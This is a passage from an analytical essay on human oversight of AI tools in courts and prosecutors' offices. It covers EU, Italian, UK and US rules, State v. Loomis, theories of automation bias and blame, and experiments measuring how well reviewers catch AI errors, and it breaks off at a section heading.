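Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, mainly addresses the provider, the company that builds the system. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

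Under the Act, a court or prosecutor's office that uses an AI system is a "deployer" and has its own duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the main duty, which is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, although EU data protection rules for criminal investigations allow authorities to delay or restrict this notice.

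Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, the individual has to request the explanation, which covers the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Someone who doesn't know that software suggested the offence label is unlikely to ask, so this right depends heavily on the notice.

Bruno, the invented clerk who accepts 80% of wrong suggestions, could work in an office that appears to meet all these requirements. He has taken the course, his screen shows a warning about automation bias, the reject button works and the office keeps its logs. A regulator could fairly argue that oversight is not "effective" under Article 14 if four out of five errors get through, but the article does not specify what rate of missed errors makes oversight ineffective.

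The Act contains one stricter rule, for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in CCTV footage. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in fields such as law enforcement. The Act has no similar rule for offence labels or draft judgments, so the person reviewing them has the power to disagree but no express duty to check each one.

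### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties for court tools do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for all Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). EU lawmakers blamed the postponement on delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

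The Act generally applies to systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A prosecutor's office that installs an offence classifier in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties apply. The Turin models would be retrained on staff corrections, and it isn't clear when retraining becomes a significant design change.

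The Omnibus did not change the right to an explanation in Article 86, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A party who invoked the right before December 2027 would probably face an argument about whether any court tool yet counts as high-risk.

The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. A court can therefore show compliance more easily by offering a training module, whether or not its clerks learn to spot a bad label.

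### Italy reserves the decision to the magistrate

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 already applies. Under Article 15, whenever judicial work involves AI, the magistrate, which in Italy means a judge or a prosecutor, must make every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting judicial measures. Until the AI Act is fully in operation, the Ministry of Justice must authorise the testing and use of AI in the ordinary courts and prosecutors' offices.

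This causes a problem for the Turin design, which would let administrative staff validate the offence label. If choosing between "threat" and "stalking" applies the law to the facts, then Article 15 reserves that choice to a prosecutor. The office could reply that the label is a provisional entry for routing the file and that a prosecutor makes the real decision later, but this is hard to reconcile with a three-day deadline that may depend on the first entry. A prosecutor could confirm the label the same day for complaints about partners and former partners, which would take far less time than confirming all 540 daily reports.

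Article 15 specifies who decides but does not expressly require that person to verify an AI output, record it or tell the parties about it. Another article of the same law requires lawyers and other professionals to inform their clients about the AI systems they use. An Italian defendant can therefore learn about their lawyer's software more easily than about the prosecutor's.

The High Council for the Judiciary, the body that governs Italy's magistrates, issued its recommendations on 8 October 2025, two days before the law took effect. According to Cerini and colleagues, the recommendations distinguish strictly judicial work from organisational work. In strictly judicial work, magistrates may not use AI unless it meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and it must not influence the judge's reasoning or the assessment of facts and law. In organisational work, they may use AI if its use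 is secure, traceable and supervised by a person. The Council also wants AI outputs to be verifiable and urges the development of an internal AI platform for the justice system.

Two parts of this scheme do not fit well with current EU rules. The Council counts document summarisation as organisational, whereas the Commission may treat software that selects the key arguments from a hearing transcript as high-risk. The Council also expected magistrates to use only certified and registered high-risk systems from 2026, but under the Omnibus, providers do not have to certify their systems until December 2027. For now, the ministry's authorisation is the main control.

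### Guidance in England and Wales and the US federal courts

The senior judiciary of England and Wales updated its AI guidance for judicial office holders in October 2025. The guidance accepts AI for administrative tasks but, as Cerini and colleagues note, cautions judges against relying on it for legal research or reasoning without independent verification. Judges must check the accuracy of AI-generated information before using it, and they are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. The CCJE's opinion takes the same position on drafts by human clerks.

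Under the guidance, judges generally need not disclose the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, which is the traditional view. This is easier to defend for a clerk's memo than for an AI summary. An appeal court can read a judge's published reasons and correct a legal error whatever its source. But if the summary left out a party's argument and the judge never saw it, the reasons may still look complete, and the party won't know that AI may be why the judge didn't address the argument.

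In July 2025, a task force of the US federal courts' central administrative office issued interim guidance on AI. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases. It recommends that users independently verify all AI output and states that they are accountable for work done with AI. It also encourages individual courts to adopt their own policies, so policies may differ between districts. It suggests that judges consider whether to disclose AI use. State disclosure rules can also be narrow. California, for example, requires its courts to disclose AI use only when a work given to the public consists entirely of AI output.

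### New York's different rules for lawyers and judges

New York's court system has gone further in writing binding rules, which Williams describes. Its Interim AI Policy applies to all judges and court employees and requires them to complete AI training. The policy describes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may produce incorrect or fabricated citations and analysis. An advisory committee of the courts adds that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should independently verify the output before relying on it.

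That distinction is clear in theory but hard to check. A judge who asks a model to write up a decision already made has delegated only the drafting. If the judge decides while reading the draft, the judge may have delegated some of the judgment too, and the finished ruling would look the same.

Court staff may use only tools that the system's technology division has approved. Approval means that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it is suitable for any particular task, though a busy clerk could easily assume that it is.

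A separate rule for people who file documents in court, Part 161, took effect in June 2026. It includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Under the model rule, lawyers and people representing themselves must understand the capabilities and limitations of their AI tools, carefully review AI-assisted filings, and make sure the filings contain no fabricated cases or statutes. Their signature certifies that they did the review, and a judge can impose sanctions if they didn't.

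Judges sign rulings without making a similar certification. The difference is partly justified because lawyers are advocates and an opponent can point out a false citation to the judge. Parties can appeal a ruling, but they must first suspect an error, and an appeal costs money and takes months. If signing a certificate makes lawyers more careful, it would probably do the same for judges. The rule for lawyers needs another justification if it doesn't make them more careful.

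### Risk scores and reasons in State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a different approach in State v. Loomis (2016). It limited how a judge may use an algorithm's output and required other reasons for the decision. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The trial judge referred to the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

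Loomis argued that this violated due process for three reasons. He couldn't test whether the score was accurate, because the company treated its method as a trade secret. The tool compared him with groups of other offenders, although he had a right to an individual sentence. It also took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records used in his assessment, even though he couldn't see how the company weighed them.

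Under the court's conditions, a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rely on group data, and that no validation study for Wisconsin's population has been completed. They must also warn that research suggests such tools may rate minority offenders as higher risk more often than they should, and that the developers of COMPAS did not design it for sentencing.

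Of the rules discussed here, this one is the strictest about giving reasons. An appeal court can enforce it by reading the transcript, but can't see whether the score changed the sentence. The trial judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may well have been right, but anyone who has seen a high-risk score can find independent reasons for a severe sentence in a criminal record, and may sincerely believe those reasons were enough.

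A judge learns from the warnings that the tool might be wrong, but not how often it is wrong about people like the defendant. The judge could discount every score a little, or could stop noticing the warnings after reading the same paragraph in every report. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

Under the AI Act, a court tool like COMPAS would be high-risk, and no exceptions would apply, because the Commission considers that such tools profile people. From December 2027, an EU defendant could expect to be told about the score and could request an explanation of its role. Loomis had the score from the start but could not get the method used to calculate it.

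### Who would notice a missing check

The rules overlap a good deal on responsibility and much less on what the parties and the appeal court get to see.

| | Force | Check the output? | Tell the parties? | Logs or reasons? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 | Reviewer must be able to | Yes, with limits in criminal investigations | Logs, and an explanation on request | National authorities |
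| Italy's Law 132 | Binding | No express duty | No duty on magistrates | No AI-specific duty | Ministry authorises tools |
| Italian High Council | Advice | Yes, through supervision | None that Cerini and colleagues mention | Traceable use | No penalty of its own |
| England and Wales | Advice | Yes | Not generally | No AI-specific duty | No penalty of its own |
| US federal courts | Advice | Yes | Judge should consider it | Not specified | Left to individual courts |
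| New York staff policy | Binding | Yes | None that Williams mentions | Courts keep prompts | The court system |
| Loomis | Binding in Wisconsin | No | Defendant sees the score | Independent reasons | Appeal courts |

Enforcement is weakest when the official reads the output. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the authorities that supervise AI systems in courts must not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. An inspector could examine the interface, the training records and the logs, but could not tell a judge that she had read a file too quickly. Judicial independence is a good reason for that limit, but it leaves careless approval to appeal courts and disciplinary bodies, which usually hear about a case only after somebody has spotted a mistake.

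All these rules can show who was responsible, and some also preserve evidence of what that person saw, but none shows that the person checked the AI's suggestion. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, describes ways to assess oversight that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether it works. A checklist would confirm that Bruno's office has a trained reviewer, a warning on the screen and a working reject button. An experiment would put known errors in his queue and count how many he caught. None of the rules in the table expressly requires such an experiment.

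## Theoretical arguments: can a human approver carry the responsibility?

Some scholars think that rules making approvers responsible for AI output require people to do something they do badly, then expose them to blame when they fail. Others worry that an official's freedom to overrule the software may make decisions less lawful.

### Why a person should decide

The best argument for human approval is about a judge's authority and doesn't assume that people are more accurate than software. A judge's power belongs to an office, and the law sets out who can hold that office, when they must withdraw from a case and how they can lose the office. The CCJE says that a judicial assistant is not part of the tribunal, and there is no better reason to count a program as part of it. If the woman who complained about her former partner ends up in court, she has a right to a decision from someone with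 the authority to make it, even if a computer would have reached the same one.

Parties also have a claim to reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) connects the legitimacy of a legal system to people's chance to tell their own story, which they can do only if they know the account they have to answer. The paper adds that algorithms often can't give satisfying reasons, a weaker objection now that language models write fluent ones. But a judge who gives reasons is also committed to them. A party can challenge the judge's provisional view at the hearing and may change the judge's mind, and the next litigant can ask the judge to apply the same reasoning again.

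Appeal and discipline also need a responsible person. An appeal court can correct a ruling without blaming anyone, but it has to know whose decision it is reviewing and the grounds for that decision. A disciplinary body needs a person it can reprimand for breaching a duty, which it can't do to a faulty program, although the office can stop using the program.

For these reasons, Crootof and colleagues think it might be right to keep judges at the centre of sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately. They also describe a case where human review seems to have improved accuracy. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human reviewed. The reviewed cases may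 have differed from the others, so review may not explain the whole gap. The error rate among reviewed cases was still too high for an office to rely on an accusation just because a human had reviewed it.

All these arguments support a judge who decides. They support a judge who approves only if approving involves deciding.

### Can people do the checking?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that human approvers mostly can't carry the responsibility. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and policies for particular tools. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. An agency can comply with the first twenty by adding a person who clicks "accept". The last seven don't define "meaningful", but under them reviewers should broadly be free to disagree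 with the system, understand it and avoid depending on it.

Green argues that the evidence undermines all three expectations. People who are free to override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase their trust in an output even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify outputs. Human approval also raises an old puzzle about automation, in which an office adopts a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

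Green also finds a contradiction in the Loomis judgment. The Wisconsin court approved of risk scores because they could improve sentencing, but it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway, and a score can't improve sentencing if it never changes a sentence. In partial defence of the court, a surprising score could lead a judge to reread the file and find an independent reason to change the sentence, but this depends on the judge actually rereading it.

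The objection is strongest for predictions, because a judge who sees a high risk score can't look up whether the defendant will reoffend. Green's claim that judging a prediction is harder than making one doesn't apply when a reviewer can check the output quickly, as when a clerk reads the one-page complaint behind a "threat" label or a judge takes a minute to look up a cited case. The claim does apply to omissions, because a reviewer can find them only by going back to the source.

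Green would keep the human but require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that people can oversee it. Researchers would test the tool first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's written case. Without evidence that oversight works, the agency could not use the tool in a shared decision. The agency would keep monitoring after the launch.

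The testing part of this proposal suits courts well. Italy's Ministry of Justice already has to authorise court AI, so it could ask for the results of a test with planted errors. The test should last for weeks, because people who know they are being tested are likely to read more carefully than usual. Political approval is harder to apply to courts, because a ministry or council that picks judges' tools could gain some influence over their rulings. The judiciary would need its own say in the choice.

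Green would still object to some tools even if human review were perfect, because a tool can be unjust when it works properly. Catching such a tool's errors makes it easier to defend but doesn't make it less unjust.

### A hypothetical count of the errors that remain

A simple model shows what a test of oversight has to measure. Suppose an office receives N documents a day, the AI gets a share e of them wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share c of those errors. Then N × e × (1 − c) errors remain each day.

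The Turin office receives 540 crime reports each day. If the AI got 5% of them wrong, it would make 27 errors a day. A reviewer who caught 80% of those errors would miss 5.4 a day, and one who caught 50% would miss 13.5. The error rate and both catch rates are invented, though researchers have measured catch rates for some tasks. Anna and Bruno, the two invented clerks, caught 90% and 20%.

The share of errors the clerk catches may also depend on how common errors are. Crootof and colleagues list difficulty staying vigilant among the known weaknesses of people who monitor machines, and staying vigilant probably gets harder as errors get rarer. If the supplier halves the error rate to 2.5% and the clerk, now more trusting, catches 60% of errors instead of 80%, the register will still contain 5.4 errors a day, even though the product has improved.

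### Bearing the blame and having control

Under most of the rules, the person who approved those 5.4 or 13.5 errors would have to answer for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why this can be unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

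One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned further down that Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had started replacing the part, though not yet on this plane.

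Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made a fatal mistake, but argues that engineers and managers had shaped what the pilots could see and do. Control was spread across many people, but US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight.

The CCJE's rule that judges answer for their clerks' drafts is reasonable because a judge can instruct and question a clerk. A judge who receives a draft from software may not have chosen the program, can't change how it works and may not know where it usually fails. Under the same rule, the judge would be just as responsible for the software's draft but have less control over it.

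Under a useful test from Crootof and colleagues, blaming a person is fair only if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. A judge who spends a day on a draft with the full file may meet this test. A Turin clerk would have the power to reject a label, and the complaint supplies much of the information. But an administrative employee may lack the legal training to tell stalking from a threat, and 540 reports a day leave little time for each one.

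The office controls how much time clerks have to check each report. Suppose a careful check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, while a glance takes one minute and catches 50%. Checking all 540 reports carefully would take 45 staff hours a day, and glancing at them would take nine. The extra 36 hours would prevent about eight errors. A chief prosecutor might reasonably decide to use that time elsewhere, but that would be the chief prosecutor's decision, and it would be wrong to discipline a clerk for the eight errors that resulted.

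Responsibility could also be divided according to what each party controls. The clerk would answer for errors that a proper check in the available time would have caught. The office would answer for staffing, training and the design of the queue, and the supplier for its accuracy claims and any known weaknesses it didn't disclose. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports such a division. It classifies how human-in-the-loop systems fail, finds that many of the failures are outside the human's control, and urges lawmakers to assign responsibility without scapegoating that person.

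The risk is that nobody ends up responsible. Elish discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a failure that no single person seems to have caused it. A court can limit this risk by separating responsibility for the ruling from blame for the error. One judge signs and explains the ruling, which can be corrected on appeal. If the ruling contains a false statement, an inquiry into how it got there can still find that the judge read as carefully as could be expected but the AI supplier did not take enough care.

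Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and investigators and the press blamed the software and its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have seen the fault. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiry had established the cause. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a widely reported accident. A fabricated citation in a judgment could become news within a day, with the judge named and the software not yet investigated. But Elish studied public blame in the United States, not legal liability, and a disciplinary body with access to good logs could reach a fairer result than the press.

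### Nine jobs for one reviewer

Part of the problem is that lawmakers rarely say what role the human should play. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm does something badly and that people do it well, so they add a person. They overlook that working with the algorithm changes how well the person does it.

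The paper identifies nine roles that such a person might play. The human may correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, justify the decision, protect the dignity of the people affected, or be accountable. The human may also serve as proof that somebody took some action on the risk, slow the process down, keep a job, or help users deal with the system. One person can fill several of these roles, but the roles require different things. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains the result must understand how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it, and someone who absorbs blame only needs to be present.

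A prosecutor's office could easily confuse the different purposes of an approval step. Under the Turin proposal, clerks would correct labels and take full responsibility for them, while processing reports faster than before. If the law also requires them to slow the process down, they can't meet both demands. Lawyers who say that only they can catch the software's errors may be right, but they also have jobs to protect, and Crootof and colleagues want people to state that motive openly when it exists. If the concern is accuracy, a better model might improve it more than another reviewer would.

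One proposed remedy is to state what role the human approver has and regulate the whole system in which the approver works. US railway rules do this for train controls. Designers must build controls that limit how much information operators have to process, show them what the automation did and why, and make mistakes easy to reverse. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with experience. A prosecutor's office could do the same by recording what share of AI errors it expects its clerks to catch and comparing that with the actual share every few months.

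Naming the human's role won't settle a conflict between two roles, such as ensuring accuracy and protecting dignity. Railways also discover many of their failures through crashes, but a wrong offence label may never come to light, so a court that borrowed the railways' rules would have to search for its errors.

### When the human departs from the law

Besides deferring to software too much, reviewers may also override it when they shouldn't. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) is puzzled that lawmakers want a human in the loop even in fields where automation has performed well, such as health care and transport. For courts, the most direct evidence comes from two comparisons of language models with professional judges.

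In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In different versions of the case, the defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal, and the precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. Across 100 runs, GPT-4o tended to follow the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, much as the students had, while the judges did the reverse. When the defendant was remorseful and the precedent supported upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while most of the judges overturned it.

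None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so an appeal court would have seen only ordinary legal argument. This is a problem for anyone who defends human judgment on the grounds that judges explain their decisions. Three of the 31 judges also gave reasons that contradicted their own decision, which GPT-4o never did. However, the sample was small, and the judges had only an hour.

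*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026), their second paper, uses a more ordinary dispute. A passenger severely injured in a car accident claims $750,000, and the judge must decide whether to apply Kansas law, which caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which doesn't. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52% of the time. Sympathy didn't explain the judges' choices this time, but they seem to have disliked the cap, since 31% applied it although the law required it in 46% of their cases.

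The result depends on the model. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (92%), GPT-4o (90%), o4-mini (79%) and Llama 4 Maverick (75%). Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored only 50%. GPT-4.1 did so because it always applied the law of the state where both parties lived, even when the court's own rule called for the law of the place of the accident. A reviewer who knew that rule would have caught the error in any single case. *Judge AI* also tested o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro). All except GPT-4.1 decided more like the students than like the judges.

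Posner and Saran are cautious about calling the judges' departures errors. Half of the car accident cases used a flexible standard, which applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute, and a judge could lawfully weigh each state's connections to the dispute differently. A long tradition in legal theory also holds that judges keep the law tolerable by bending rules that would produce injustice. They go further in *Judge AI*, arguing that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge because it decided like students and few people would prefer students to judges. But students may be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charm. The paper is more convincing when it suggests letting AI decide some low-stakes disputes that depend on mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results.

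No judge reviewed a model's draft in either experiment, so neither shows that approval makes decisions worse. They do show that reviewers who disagree with the software aren't always correcting an error.

### Counting the errors that reviewers add

The hypothetical model can include a term, i, for the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The total number of errors is then N × e × (1 − c) + N × (1 − e) × i. With 540 reports a day and a 5% error rate, the AI gets 513 right, so a reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of those adds about five errors a day.

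| Hypothetical arrangement, 540 reports a day | AI errors missed | Errors the human makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, 5% wrong | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Reviewer catches 80%, spoils 1% | 5.4 | 5.1 | 10.5 |
| Reviewer catches 50%, spoils 1% | 13.5 | 5.1 | 18.6 |
| Reviewer catches 50%, spoils 3% | 13.5 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| Clerk without AI, 3% wrong | 0 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

In this example, the careful reviewer with AI makes fewer errors than a clerk working without it, while the reviewer who catches only half the errors makes more. If unaided clerks got 6% wrong, they would make 32.4 errors, more than under any other arrangement. An office therefore can't tell whether the software helps without measuring its staff's error rate before they used it.

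Review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × i, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors the reviewer catches, and i is the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils. This condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, it would make 5.4 errors a day across 540 reports. A reviewer who caught half of them and spoiled 1% of the correct reports would raise the total to about eight. A second reader could check every override before it took effect, which would be far less work than rereading all the reports. But this check would also discourage correct overrides and lower the catch rate.

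The count also scores every departure from the expected answer as a mistake and gives every mistake equal weight. This is roughly acceptable for routing files but a poor way to judge sentencing, where two careful judges can lawfully disagree and the defendant has a claim to be heard by one of them.

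## Controlled experiments: do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

An experiment can estimate what an office's staff would have decided without the AI's suggestions, which a log of accepted suggestions can't show. Researchers give reviewers cases with known answers, randomly choose who sees the AI's suggestions, and compare the two groups' errors. The experiment closest to a court's daily work comes from Los Angeles. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Default Assistant, a tool that Stanford researchers built with the county's Superior Court.

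### Debt cases that nobody contests

If a defendant doesn't answer a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, and the court can rule without hearing the other side. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases. The plaintiffs in this study are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. A judgment can let them take money from the debtor's wages. In a default case, nobody is there to object if evidence is missing, so the defendant depends on the court to check.

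The court sends as many as 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff. California law requires a debt buyer to show, among other things, how much the debtor owed, who has owned the debt since, and that the last payment came within the four years before the lawsuit. A file is about 55 pages long, and Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's attorneys spend four minutes on each one.

The researchers first audited this manual review. Trained law students rechecked 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, at about 14 minutes per case. Three students answered each question separately, and the majority answer counted as correct. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases, for example because the debt was too old or the plaintiff had not proved that it owned the debt. In 10%, the judgment should have been for less money, and 32% contained errors that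 the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment. If the 4% rate holds for all 30,000 requests, the court wrongly grants about 1,200 judgments a year without using AI.

The audit's own answers are open to some dispute. The students who checked the files agreed with each other 88% of the time on the question about the last payment and the time limit.

### Finding the quotation before writing the recommendation

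The Default Assistant looks for evidence before it produces a conclusion. Software converts the file to text and stores it page by page. For each legal question, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant, and a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) picks out the sentences and tables needed to answer it.

Language models sometimes invent quotations, so the software then searches the file for each one. It replaces the model's version with the file's exact words if it finds the passage, and discards the quotation otherwise. The model then writes its recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer sees all this under the question and can open the original page to read a passage in context. Agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing, because the reviewer has to choose an answer either way.

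This procedure guards against fabricated quotations, but other errors remain possible. The model can misread a genuine sentence, which a reviewer may notice by reading it. The search can also miss a page. Suppose the complaint gives one date for the last payment and an account statement on page 40 gives an earlier one. If the software misses page 40, a reviewer who opens only the cited page will confirm a real quotation and still get the answer wrong. Worledge and colleagues report that retrieval failures were rare in the 20 cases they used to develop the tool.

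They also tested whether the assistant treats defendants differently by replacing the defendant's name in 155 files with names that suggest different races and genders. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This test did not include a human reviewer.

### Sixty-six students and a ten-minute limit

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. They split the students at random into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups had the same files, the same list of legal requirements and a ten-minute countdown for each case, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations and citations. The analysis covers 204 case evaluations in each group.

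Average accuracy across the seven requirements rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88.4% to 93.7%. Students with the assistant also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49. Their confidence rose slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The clearest gains came on questions that require searching through the file, where a citation saves the most work because the answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. Errors fell by 62% on the balance of the debt when the lender wrote it off, by 48% on the debtor's address, and by 47% on the last payment and limitation period. They fell by only 5% on whether the plaintiff's request matched the original complaint, which a student can check by comparing two short passages.

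On the limitation question, students with the assistant made fewer errors mainly because they wrongly rejected fewer files. The correct answer was "not satisfied" in 32 of the 204 evaluations. Students without the assistant spotted 91% of these, or about 29, but only 41% of their rejections were right, so they must have rejected about 71 files, 42 of them wrongly. Students with the assistant spotted 97%, or about 31, and 57% of their rejections were right, so they must have rejected about 54 files, 23 of them wrongly. Total errors fell from about 45 to 24, and 19 of the 21 errors avoided were wrongful rejections.

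The paper's figures for three broader classes of defect give similar approximate counts. A file can appear in more than one row.

| Defect | Defective files | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Valid files wrongly rejected without AI | Valid files wrongly rejected with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and limitation period | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Court should refuse judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 | 35 | 17 |
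| Amount should be lower | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| Plaintiff could correct the error | 44 | 38 | 39 | 50 | 29 |

The second row matters most for a defendant who never answered. There, students with the assistant got one more file right out of 11. That is too few to tell whether a court using it would refuse more of the judgments it should. Most of the measured benefit went to debt buyers, whose valid claims the unassisted students often rejected. The third row looks better for defendants because students with the assistant caught six more defects, though they also made about four more wrongful rejections. Worledge and colleagues caution that this change comes down to one or two cases, and some files went to several students.

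### How many of the AI's own mistakes got through

To measure over-reliance, the researchers compared students who saw the assistant's wrong recommendations with students who reviewed the same files unaided. They counted it as over-reliance when the assisted student followed the AI and the unaided one got the answer right. This comes close to what is missing from Bruno's log, but the unaided student is an imperfect stand-in for the assisted student working alone. One student may read more carefully than the other, and the difference would look like over-reliance.

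Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They over-relied on it across the requirements, but only in a few files for each, and they gained more by adopting correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones.

The students also overrode some correct recommendations, and the number can be roughly estimated from the published accuracy figures. The 204 evaluations each covered seven requirements, which makes 1,428 decisions. Students alone got about 165 of these wrong, the assistant alone about 106, and students with the assistant about 90. If the students caught more than half of the assistant's 106 errors, fewer than 53 remained, so at least 37 of their 90 errors came from rejecting a correct recommendation.

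The human reviewers therefore made about 16 fewer errors in 1,428 decisions than the assistant would have made alone, and the researchers did not show that this difference was statistically significant. A court could still have good reasons to keep a person in charge of these files, but those reasons would concern who has the authority to give judgment more than accuracy.

### From students to court staff

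Court staff differ from these students in ways that could shift the results in either direction. They often have months of experience and have handled hundreds of cases, so they may know which documents tend to contradict the complaint. They also have much less time. The assisted students took 37 seconds per requirement, or a little over four minutes for all seven, which is slightly more than the court's attorneys now spend without AI. Under a four-minute limit, unaided reviewers would probably miss more defects, so the assistant might help more than it did in the trial. But reviewers with the assistant would also have less time to open the cited pages, and might follow more of its mistakes.

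The time limit also affected the scoring. When ten minutes ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. Most requirements were satisfied, so this rule probably raised the measured accuracy of slower students, who more often worked without AI. On defective files it lowered their measured accuracy, because an unfinished check counted as a missed defect. In a real court, the same rule would grant judgment against someone because the reviewer had run out of time.

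The largest gap in the study is between the court and the students who had no AI. In a random sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six that the court should have refused, and the court had refused none of them. Students without the assistant rejected about eight of the 11 files with defects that serious. They had more time and worked through an explicit checklist, which isn't standard practice at the court. They also rejected many valid claims, so the court couldn't just copy them. Still, a checklist and a few more minutes might achieve much of the benefit expected from the assistant, and the court could test that cheaply.

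The trial lasted one four-hour session. Over months, staff might learn where the assistant tends to fail, or they might stop checking it because it is usually right. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court to find out. How often staff see a recommendation may also matter. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which judges are more likely to follow an algorithm's advice when they receive it in a larger share of their cases. If real reviewers behave this way, a trial that provides recommendations for every file will give different results from one that provides them for only half.

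### Explanations, highlights and citations

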